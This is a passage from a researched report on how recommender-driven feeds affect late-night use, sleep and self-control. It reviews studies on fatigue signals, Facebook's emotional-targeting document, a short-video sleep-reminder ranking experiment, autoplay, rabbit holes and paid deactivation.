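Nothing in the design measures tiredness. Zhu and colleagues describe the differences as taste, with soft music in the morning and ambient music late at night. But in their offline tests, the model learns from whether the listener finished a track. Like watch time, that signal doesn't separate enjoyment from trouble stopping. A video feed built this way could learn to give tired people more of the same at 1 a.m. without any variable for fatigue. We don't know whether any video feed does this, and a music app is a poor place to look because a quiet song may help people sleep.

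Evidence on the other signs is thinner. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) uses records donated by TikTok users to try to predict whether a person will watch at least a tenth of the next video. The model's inputs include the number of videos and the time watched so far in the session. TikTok could easily use the same inputs, but the researchers built this model themselves, so it doesn't show what TikTok's ranking uses. Apps can also easily record slower or more passive scrolling, but no public evidence shows that a deployed feed treats it as a sign of tiredness. Outside researchers have little data on how feeds change over the day. *Temporal Content Consumption on TikTok*, which follows people's sessions from morning to night, has six participants.

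Engineers usually use "user fatigue" to mean boredom rather than tiredness. *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for people growing tired of items that resemble what they have just seen. In data on tens of millions of users of the short-video app Kuaishou, people became less likely to watch a video properly once they had watched many from the same category. The paper's model therefore lowers its estimate of a user's interest in an item the more that item resembles recent ones. This makes the feed less repetitive, which most users would welcome, but it also removes one reason a sleepy person might have to put the phone down.

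A system could also infer a weakness without any obvious sign of it. In *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) call people vulnerable when a lasting or momentary psychological characteristic makes it particularly hard for them to choose autonomously. Their main example is depression. If depressed users engage more with hopeless content, a system that maximises engagement will show them more of it, just as it shows more taco recipes to people who like tacos. Tiredness would be a momentary characteristic, and they note that researchers have found passing states harder to recognise from digital records than lasting traits. But if many users are tired at 1 a.m., a system can use the hour instead of detecting tiredness in each person.

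### The 2017 Facebook document

The best-known allegation that a platform inferred when people were vulnerable is about advertising, and it involves emotions rather than tiredness. In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* says the document described how algorithms could work out from young people's posts and contacts when they felt "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". Advertisers could then reach users as young as 14 when they "need a confidence boost". Ponsford writes in *Duopoly* that Facebook had prepared the document for a bank. Cabulea (2017) reports in *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* that it drew on data from over six million young people.

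Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the story misleading and stated that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". The company said that a researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review.

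Eight years later, a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from US senator Charles Grassley (2025) cast doubt on this denial by quoting messages between Facebook staff about how to answer the story. Joel Kaplan, then head of global public policy, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or feelings. Rob Sherman, then its deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

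Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, goes much further in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025). She told the US Senate that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her time there and that the company sold advertisers access to teenagers in a fragile state. She cites marketing research from 2016 on how to "tap into emotions" and a patent application on inferring personality, including emotional stability, from people's activity on the network.

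These sources show that Facebook analysed young people's emotions and presented the results to an advertiser, but not that it sold access to individual teenagers at bad moments. Companies patent many things they never use, and the messages that Grassley quotes show only that senior staff could not rule such targeting out. Facebook's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because aggregated data can reveal the hours at which young people tend to feel low. An advertiser could buy ads for those hours without learning anything about any one person. A feed could use the time of day in the same way.

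### Tiredness and self-control

The loop also depends on the psychological claim that tired people are worse at stopping. The best-known theory behind this claim is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that effort uses up. The theory has not held up well. In the original experiment, reported in *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998), people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolates later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for people who had been free to eat the chocolates.

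Large replications have found almost no ego-depletion effect. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, ran one version of the experiment with 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. They found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. This theory therefore can't support the popular idea that a hard day at work drains people's willpower, so that they can't resist a feed in the evening.

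However, these experiments tested only a few minutes of mental effort. The evidence on lack of sleep is better. *Effects of Two Nights Sleep Deprivation and Two Nights Recovery Sleep on Response Inhibition* (Drummond, Paulus and Tapert, 2006) tested people on a task in which they had to press a button at some signals and hold back at others. After one night without sleep, they more often pressed when they should have held back. That is a real loss of impulse control, but they had been awake longer, and were doing a different task, than someone who has been up for 17 hours and is deciding at midnight whether to watch another clip.

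Research on bedtime procrastination comes closer to this situation. Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014), in *Bedtime Procrastination*, define it as going to bed later than intended when nothing external prevents it. In their survey of 177 people, those who reported more of it also reported weaker self-regulation and less sleep. The survey can't show that weak self-regulation caused the late nights, and the body clock is another possible explanation. In a diary study of employees, *Why Don't You Go to Bed on Time?* (Kühnel, Syrek and Dreher, 2018) found that people with a naturally late rhythm put off going to bed more on working days. Some of them may be scrolling at midnight because they aren't sleepy yet.

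A platform's records of late-night use don't by themselves show that someone is tired, let alone that tiredness is keeping them online. The people online at 2 a.m. include night workers, insomniacs and people who got up at noon, while many of the sleepiest have already gone to bed.

### Feeds and sleep

Phones affect sleep in several ways, and only some involve ranking. In *Evening Use of Light-Emitting eReaders*, Chang, Aeschbach and colleagues (2015) had twelve people read for four hours before bed, on a bright screen for five nights and on paper for another five. With the screen, they took about ten minutes longer to fall asleep and were less alert the next morning. The study didn't involve a feed, so the result gives a rough idea of how much a bright screen alone can delay sleep.

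*Effect of Restricting Bedtime Mobile Phone Use* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial closer to everyday life, in which half of 38 participants were asked to stop using their phones 30 minutes before bed. After four weeks, they reported falling asleep sooner and sleeping longer than the other half. This suggests that using a phone at bedtime worsens sleep, but the study was small, and participants knew which group they were in when they reported their sleep.

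*Screen Use at Bedtime and Sleep Duration and Quality Among Youths* (Brosnan, Haszard and colleagues, 2024) measured the timing of screen use more accurately by filming 79 young people aged 11 to 14 on four evenings. Screen use in the two hours before they got into bed had little relation to how long they slept. Once they were in bed, each extra ten minutes of interactive use, such as gaming or messaging, was associated with about nine minutes less sleep. This is a correlation, but the nearly one-for-one ratio suggests that screens reduce sleep mainly by taking up time people would otherwise spend asleep. If so, a feed can harm sleep most by delaying when someone stops using it.

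Evidence on feeds is scarcer. Uttara Ananthakrishnan and Saharsh Agarwal studied what happens when people start using TikTok, and the University of Washington's Foster School of Business describes their work as the first to establish a causal link between TikTok use and overall screen time and sleep behaviour. The study covers the whole app, including its endless supply of short videos, so it can't isolate the effect of the ranking. *Infinite Scroll*, a study by the British research agency Revealing Reality, examined the TikTok use of 21 children in detail. Much of that use took place during the night, and the children described compulsive use and disrupted sleep. A sample of 21 is too small to show how common this is, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the children would have done without the feed.

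European regulators treat night-time use as one indicator of harm. A direct test of whether ranking affects sleep would have to randomise the ranking and then measure sleep, and none of these studies did both. The largest experiment on late-night ranking randomised a change to the feed but measured only app use.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo, Yao and Zhang report this experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. It ran in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app. The platform wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night use, or at least to show that it was trying. It asked 28 celebrities to record videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way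 that it was late and time to sleep.

The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. From 29 April to 6 May it changed one thing in the treatment group's ranking:

score = f(user, video, context) + b × (1 if all three conditions hold, otherwise 0)

The first term is the normal ranking score, which already takes the time of day into account. The second term boosts only reminder videos, and only when the user is in the treatment group, the time is between 1 and 5 a.m., and the user has not yet received a reminder. The platform didn't tell the researchers how large b was. With the boost, a reminder that would normally have scored too low could replace another video in the feed, but this wasn't guaranteed.

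Luo and colleagues analysed a random sample of 200,000 people who had used the app on the first day, half from each group. In the treatment group, 18.48 per cent received a reminder, compared with 2.26 per cent in the control group. The campaign was meant to send people to bed, but it increased the treatment group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75 per cent relative to the control group, and its total use by 2.18 per cent.

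The increase continued after the campaign ended. The estimates below come from weekly totals, so the first week's figures differ slightly from the daily ones above.

| Week | Increase in use between 1 and 5 a.m. | Increase in total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 week later | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 weeks later | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| 4 weeks later | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | 4.8% | 0.9% |
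| 8 weeks later | 3.6% | not distinguishable from zero |

The increase in night use is well beyond what chance could produce in every week. The increase in total use is much less certain after the campaign, when several weekly estimates only narrowly exceed that level.

Two checks support the basic result. Treatment made no difference to exposure or use among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign and so could not receive the boost. The campaign also didn't affect the time people spent watching live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control.

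More than four-fifths of the treatment group never saw a reminder, so the averages should understate the effect on those who did. Dividing the average effect by the difference in exposure between the groups gives an estimate for people who saw a reminder only because of the boost. Their night use rose by an estimated 93 per cent or so during the campaign week. This calculation assumes that the boost affected people only by showing them a reminder. Even if that is true, the effect is surprisingly large for one short clip among the thousands of videos in a week's feed, and another platform should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the estimate.

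### Better recommendations or a stronger hold

Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed a taste for celebrity content that the system had rarely tested. Their mathematical model explains why one trial could have a lasting effect. Let θ be a user's true taste for a kind of content and m the system's current estimate of it, which also determines how much of that content the user gets. After new data arrive, the estimate becomes

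new estimate = (1 − ω) × m + ω × θ

where ω, between 0 and 1, is larger when the data are more informative. Changing the ranking has a cost, so the system acts only if its estimate has moved by more than some threshold. Suppose the true taste is 0.6, the estimate 0.2 and the threshold 0.1. Ordinary use, with ω at 0.1, moves the estimate to 0.24, which is too little to change anything, so the feed stays as it is. If the reminder raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.40 and the ranking changes. It stays changed after the boost has ended.

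In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in the treatment group's recommendations was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group's, and the share of anime was 2.5 per cent higher, while the shares of books and cars videos were 2.4 and 1.8 per cent lower. Categories tended to gain more if, before the experiment, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had revised its estimates of users' tastes. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, which counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that the clips had simply worked as advertising for celebrities. Advertising should have had an especially large effect on videos related to celebrities.

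Other evidence fits this account less well. Celebrity videos, the category the system had supposedly learned most about, gained only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, far less than games. The theory also predicts the strongest effect on people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates show this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

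The late nights might also have caused the changes in the feed, rather than the reverse. The category figures combine day and night, and the platform's ranking depends on the hour. If the feed contains more games at 2 a.m. and people start watching more at that hour, games will make up a larger share of the daily total even if the system has learned nothing new about anyone's tastes.

A less favourable reading is that the system learned how to keep these people awake. The reminder reached them between 1 and 5 a.m., and if they went on watching, the system gained data on what keeps them watching at that hour. This would explain why night use was still higher after eight weeks, when the researchers could no longer detect a difference in total use. But the same pattern could also reflect real preferences, since people may want different things at night and the system had tried the new content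 only then.

Higher use of the app can't show which explanation is right, because use would rise under either one. The mathematical model can't show this either, because it assumes that people watch more when the recommendations match their tastes better. It has no equivalent of the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which keeps watching after the reflective self has had enough. Luo and colleagues leave open whether users were better off.

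The persistence also doesn't prove that the algorithm was responsible. Someone who stays up until 3 a.m. for a week may find it hard to fall asleep at midnight the week after, and will then open the app at night whatever it recommends. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of content, but a later bedtime could change the mix too, for the reason given above.

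A further experiment could separate some of these explanations. The platform could boost ordinary clips by the same celebrities, without the advice to sleep, at 2 a.m. for one group and at 2 p.m. for another. If the system is learning general tastes, the afternoon boost should also raise use at all hours for weeks. If only the night-time boost has a lasting effect, that would suggest a cause specific to late hours, such as tiredness or a shifted bedtime. The researchers would then need to measure sleep and ask people the next day whether they were glad they had stayed up.

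There is faint evidence that the reminders had the effect on some users that the platform had said it wanted. Among users who had not opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign, those in the treatment group used it at night about 2 per cent less than those in the control group. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, the advice to go to bed slightly reduced night use among people who didn't usually stay up, and the overall rise came from habitual night users.

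## How feeds capture and hold attention

How long someone stays on a feed depends on both the ranking and the interface. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes how the two work together on the Chinese platform that ran the sleep-reminder campaign. The app opens on a full-screen video that is already playing. A swipe replaces it with the next one, and if the user doesn't swipe, the video repeats. Users of this app have to consider every video at least briefly, whereas Amazon shoppers can overlook a suggestion altogether. The company therefore learns something from every video, including those the user rejects within a second.

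Critics of recommender feeds usually point to infinite scroll, autoplay, unpredictable rewards and notifications, most of which the European Commission treats as "addictive design". The evidence against these features is uneven. A randomised trial supports the case against autoplay, while the case against unpredictable rewards rests mainly on an analogy with gambling.

### Infinite scroll

Unlike a newspaper, which has a last page, an infinite feed loads more items before the user reaches the bottom, so the user never has to stop and decide whether to continue. As the user scrolls, the app requests another batch, and the system records how long each item stayed on the screen, which can affect what the next batch contains. Ranking also helps remove the end of the feed. Someone who sees only new posts from the accounts they follow will eventually catch up, but a feed that also includes strangers'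 posts practically never runs out.

In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) had 30 people use an infinite feed and a version that made them react to each post before they could see more. People recognised significantly more of the posts from the second version, though most found it frustrating. The researchers link infinite scroll to "normative dissociation", a state of absorption in which people lose self-awareness and remember less. But having to react to a post makes people think about it, which would improve their memory of it even if infinite scroll did not cause dissociation.

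Other researchers have tried to restore stopping points by interrupting users. Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025), in *Scrolling in the Deep*, studied how 72 people responded to such interruptions over seven days, and note that users become desensitised to them. *Can't Stop* (2026) therefore compares interruptions that build up gradually, through visual interference and vibration, with a single pop-up like those on TikTok and Instagram.

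### Autoplay

With autoplay, viewers have to act to stop watching rather than to continue, as Michel and Gandon note in *Pay Attention*. If a viewer doesn't respond within a few seconds (five on Netflix), the next video starts, and the system records it as played even though the viewer may not have chosen it.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured how autoplay affected 76 fairly heavy Netflix users in the United States, who had watched about 50 minutes a day before the study. A randomly chosen half turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Afterwards, all participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers, including six months of earlier viewing for comparison.

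Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The increase was 21 minutes a day smaller in the group without autoplay. That group's sessions were also about 17 minutes shorter relative to the other group's, and the gaps between episodes were 24 seconds longer. The time between sessions didn't change detectably, which suggests that autoplay lengthens sessions but doesn't bring people back sooner.

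No one may have been watching for some of those 21 minutes. Netflix's records don't show whether someone is watching or has left the room. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and one put on a series for the dog. If autoplay keeps running after a person has fallen asleep, turning it off will reduce the recorded minutes without changing what anyone saw.

Autoplay on Netflix typically queues the next episode of a series, so studying it mostly tests the effect of the interface rather than of ranking. On a short-video feed, the ranking model chooses the next video. *WatchLens* (2026) reports a small experiment on that choice, in which 30 students used a video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The page around each video recommended similar videos for two days and varied ones for the other two, with the order reversed for half the students. Sessions were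 longer with similar recommendations. With varied ones, students went back to the main feed more often, but they left the site at about the same rate.

### Unpredictable rewards

Pulling down a screen to refresh it may bring something new or nothing, which Michel and Gandon compare to a slot machine. Swiping works in much the same way, usually bringing an ordinary clip and now and then a wonderful one. Suppose one clip in ten is wonderful and they arrive at random. After nine dull clips, the chance that the next will be wonderful is still one in ten, so the user never has an obvious moment to stop. If the feed showed all the best clips first, the user would notice the decline and could leave.

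A feed can be uneven without anyone designing it that way. A system has to try unfamiliar items on people to discover new interests, and some of those items disappoint. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) analyses real TikTok feeds as a mixture of "exploitation", which means showing people what they already like, and "exploration", which means trying something else. The system learns more from a clip when it can't predict how the user will react. An uneven feed is therefore to be expected whether the system is simply learning people's tastes or was deliberately designed to work like a slot machine.

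Michel and Gandon argue for the comparison but do not test it experimentally. A platform could test it by showing two groups the same clips, with the good ones evenly spaced for one group and randomly scattered for the other. If the second group stayed longer, unpredictability would be the cause.

### Notifications

Notifications reach people who aren't using the app. A system can time them by predicting how a person would respond now, based on their history of opening the app and responding to earlier notifications. Each notification gives the person a reason to come back, and their response helps the system predict which notifications will work on them and when.

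The timing of notifications can depend on what the system predicts. In a hypothetical example, someone has a 60 per cent chance of opening the app unprompted at 8 p.m. and a 65 per cent chance if notified. At 3 p.m. the figures are 5 and 25 per cent. A system that maximises the chance of a response will send its notification at 8 p.m., when the person was probably going to open the app anyway. A system that maximises the increase in that chance will send it at 3 p.m., when the person was probably doing something else. The second system brings in more visits by interrupting people more.

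Published trials show that notifications increase engagement but provide little evidence about timing. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses a Netflix experiment in which about 2,000 members had some chance each day of receiving a push message. The experiment lasted about a week, and a rise in engagement was detectable by the fourth day. It randomised whether members got a message, but not the hour it arrived.

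Timko and Adena (2026), in *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage*, found a much larger effect with a news app built for their experiment. People spent twice as long on a version with "behavioral design" as on a plain one. According to 190researchblog, in *The Cost of Captured Attention*, that design combined game-like features, personalised algorithms and tailored notifications, so the doubling can't be attributed to notifications alone.

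### Rabbit holes

A rabbit hole is a run of increasingly similar recommendations that results from the system's response to the user's own viewing. It is a feedback loop, because each long view brings more of the topic and so more chances to watch it. Take an invented system that updates a topic's share of the feed as follows:

after a long view: new share = share + 0.1 × (1 − share)

after "not interested": new share = 0.8 × share

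If the topic's share starts at 10 per cent, five long views raise it to 47 per cent, and it then takes seven presses of "not interested" to get it back below 10 per cent. A user with mixed feelings, who watches two of every three clips on the topic and presses the button on the third, never gets it back below 10 per cent. The share settles at around 50 per cent, where each view adds 5 percentage points and each press removes 10.

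In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the loop on TikTok using artificial accounts. Each account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking and sports betting each came to fill 44.5 per cent of the feed, and fitness 38 per cent. For accounts that skipped every video, cooking filled 8.5 per cent of the feed, and sports betting and fitness 1.5 per cent each.

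To test how the feed responds when a user's behaviour changes, the researchers copied TikTok accounts by replaying their recorded network traffic from new ones, so that accounts with the same viewing history could then behave differently. Over the next 200 videos, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16 per cent for copies that skipped them and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account without personalisation.

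TikTok's button thus has a much stronger effect than the one in the invented example, at least for cooking, though users have to find it with a long press or in the "Share" menu. The topic's share didn't keep climbing in the accounts that kept watching. It was lower than the 44.5 per cent of the first stage, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the copies had not inherited the opening searches.

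However, the loop restarts easily. Some accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again, while their copies went on skipping. The accounts that resumed got significantly more of the topic in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Such increases were less common after accounts had used "Not Interested". A responsive feed suits someone who has rediscovered cooking, but one weak evening can undo someone's effort to stay away from betting, because the system can't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. Kaplan and colleagues counted videos on broad topics and didn't measure whether the videos became more extreme or harmful. Amnesty International's audits, covered in a later section, come closer to that question.

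### Ranked and chronological feeds

Researchers can test what ranking adds to the interface by switching it off and leaving everything else in place. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known attempt, which moved a sample of consenting users to a feed with the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. As noted in the first section, use fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly over three months. The chronological feed was in some ways worse, since it contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

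For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X in 2023 to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of engagement than those who didn't. About 82 per cent of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who didn't. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

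One possible reason is that the ranked feed had already shaped people's chronological feed, because they began following political activist accounts while using it and kept following them after it was switched off. But the 24 per cent of people who started on the chronological feed may also respond differently from the rest. The engagement figures are also self-reported, and a survey can miss changes that the platform's own records would show.

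Two studies of short-video apps reduced personalisation instead. In *For you vs. for everyone*, 88 TikTok users spent a week on their normal feed and then a week on a less personalised one. In the second week they used TikTok less often and for less time, and reported more self-regulation but less enjoyment. Because everyone had the normal feed first, the novelty of the change, or of being in a study, may explain some of these differences. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which some people were paid to turn personalisation off for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Those who turned personalisation off used Douyin less afterwards than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who stopped using the app went back to their usual level of use and, surprisingly,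 reported worse mental health.

Improving a ranking that is already good has a much smaller effect than removing it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in 2025. About two months' worth of improvements to the recommender raised the number of days on which people played something by 0.21 per cent. The paper also cites an estimate that returning to the standard algorithm from ten years ago would lower that number by 4 per cent.

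Removing recommendations does not always reduce use. In *SwitchTube* (2026), 46 people spent a week with each of three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos. Median use was 117 minutes a week with the version that put recommendations first, 145 with the one that put search first, and 107 with the one that let people switch between the two. The participants also used YouTube itself heavily, for a median of 87 minutes a day on their phones, so they could easily have gone there to browse.

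### Short videos and attention span

The claim that short videos damage attention can mean either that people concentrate worse just after watching or that habitual watching makes them worse at concentrating in general. Laboratory experiments mostly test the immediate effect. The Netflix autoplay paper cites one by Jiang and Ma, who found that TikTok's design can reduce people's ability to think analytically and make them more susceptible to misinformation. Ruiz and colleagues found that people remembered posts less well with infinite scroll, which is also an immediate effect. Neither result implies that the effect lasts until the next day.

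Evidence of lasting change is weaker. People who use their phones more tend to do worse on tests of attention, but people who find it hard to concentrate may use their phones more. The Douyin experiment is more informative because it changed people's use for four weeks. Cognitive ability did not change in the group without personalisation or in the group that gave up the app. This counts against the idea that a personalised feed does large damage that a month's break would repair. It doesn't rule out damage that takes years to build up or more than a month to heal, and a general measure of cognitive ability could miss a small change in attention.

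A better test would measure how long heavy users can concentrate, assign some of them to cut down on short videos for several months, and then measure everyone again. Participants should watch no short videos on the days they are measured, or the result would mix the lasting effect with the immediate one.

### Convenience

Companies can reply that these features save people effort, and many users agree. After the autoplay trial, about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, often because they didn't want to get out of a comfortable position to find the remote. About a third planned to leave it off, and some of them said having to press a button had made them notice how many episodes they were watching. Ranking saves effort too. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), one user of Mastodon, a social network with chronological feeds,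 said an algorithm helps to sift through posts after a long time away, though users in the study generally said they preferred chronological order.

What people want also depends on why they opened the app. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, surveyed 120 American users, who mostly said that autoplay and recommendations weakened their sense of control while search and playlists supported it. In design sessions, users preferred an interface with more control when they had come with a specific purpose. Someone who wants to be entertained for an hour may reasonably prefer to make fewer decisions.

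Leaving a feature on is weak evidence of wanting it. Before the Netflix trial, 62 per cent of participants said they didn't much like content playing automatically, yet all of them had autoplay on. Autoplay is on by default, and the setting to turn it off appears only in the browser version, while most participants watched on a television. Timko and Adena tested what happens when such choices are easy to find. When their app explained its features simply and let people adjust them, people used it less but were willing to pay more for it.

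## Testing whether people's use goes against their own interests

Anyone who claims that a feed exploits its users has to show what they would have wanted instead. Viewing records can't show this, so researchers have let people restrict their own use, paid them to leave a platform, asked how much they would pay to have it switched off for everyone, and asked which posts they want to see.

### Paying to restrict one's own use

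Suppose a user will have to choose on Monday night between a second hour of videos and an hour of sleep. On Sunday, the videos seem worth $1 to her and the sleep $3. But she expects that by 11 p.m. on Monday the videos will feel worth $4, and that she will keep watching. So on Sunday she would pay up to $2 for a lock that closes the app after the first hour. Someone who expected to feel the same way on both days would pay nothing, because a lock can only take away an option. Her willingness to pay shows that she expects to make a choice on Monday that she disagrees with on Sunday.

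Buying a lock on Sunday doesn't prove that the user's Sunday preference is the right one. People usually favor that preference because she forms it without the temptation in front of her, which comes close to the standard of considered preference. Looking at who buys locks also misses people who don't foresee the problem. A user who wrongly believes on Sunday that she will go to bed on time has no reason to buy a lock.

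Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021, *Digital Addiction*) applied this logic in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits. These took effect the next day, and most of the group could not override them on the spot. Setting a limit was optional and unrewarded, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks the group used the six apps 22 minutes (16 per cent) less per day than the control group. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool.

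A second treatment tested whether using the apps is habit-forming. For three weeks the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. Using the apps less for a while apparently makes people want to use them less later. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these people still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes a day less.

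The bonus provided a second way to detect a conflict between selves. Someone who expects to earn $30 from it but prefers it to a guaranteed $35 must value the incentive to cut down. When participants chose between the bonus and fixed sums, 24 per cent said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted that incentive.

Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. They first assume that the limits removed these problems completely, so their direct effect is the 22 minutes. This assumption is cautious, since some people probably set limits that were too loose. They then use a mathematical model to add the effect of habit. Lower use weakens the habit, which lowers use further, until use in the model settles 48 minutes a day below where it began.

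The second step is less certain, so the 48-minute figure is less well established than the 22-minute one. If weaker habits were reducing use further, the effect of the limits should have grown during the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, perhaps because people lost motivation.

Individual participants also differed widely from the average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the same economists estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the study predates much of the growth of short video. The researchers also helped participants set limits that matched their own ideal use, and they expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

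None of these figures isolates the recommender's effect. A limit on Instagram also cuts off messages from friends, and web browsers are not feeds. To learn how much of the unwanted time comes from ranking, a researcher would have to randomly assign people different rankings and see whether one led them to set tighter limits or break them more often.

### Paying people to leave

Deactivation studies pay people to stay off a platform and then ask how they feel, so they use wellbeing as the measure of people's interests. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such study, which included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US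 election, and offered everyone else $25 to stay off it for only the first of those weeks. Both groups took a break, which made it less likely that their answers would differ simply because one group felt it was being treated.

Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The extra five weeks off Facebook improved an index combining these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and the extra weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Psychological interventions improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review cited in the study.

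The Instagram result is the weaker of the two. The team examined 61 outcomes, and about three of those would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The Instagram effect no longer passed after correction for this, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out.

Phone records from some participants show that all the time freed from Instagram, and most of the time freed from Facebook, went to other apps. The experiment therefore largely compares each platform with other apps, which for many people include other ranked feeds. If two feeds are equally bad for someone, swapping one for the other will have no effect. The results also apply only to people who agreed to leave for $25 a week, which excludes those most attached to the platforms.

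Smaller trials tend to find larger effects from cutting down on social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total and found that cutting down reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41), though the true effect seems to differ between studies. People in such trials usually know which group they are in, and those who expect a break to help may report that it did. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes the findings on breaks from social media as mixed.

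### Users who wish the platform did not exist

A person may have perfect self-control and still be worse off because a platform exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok users and $47 for Instagram users.

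The researchers then asked students about switching the platform off for all participating students at the university, including themselves. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for this. Averaged over all users, they would pay $24 to switch off TikTok and $6 to switch off Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that the researchers might carry out one student's choice if enough people at the university signed up.

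The two answers fit together if being the only one left out is itself a cost. Let a world without TikTok be worth zero to a student. Then

payment needed to leave alone = value of using it − value of being left out

The average user would pay $24 for there to be no TikTok, but would need to be paid $55 to leave it while others stay. Relative to having no TikTok, using it is therefore worth −$24 and being left out is worth −$79. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, since using TikTok is better than being left out but worse than having no TikTok. When asked why they still used the platforms, students most often cited fear of missing out.

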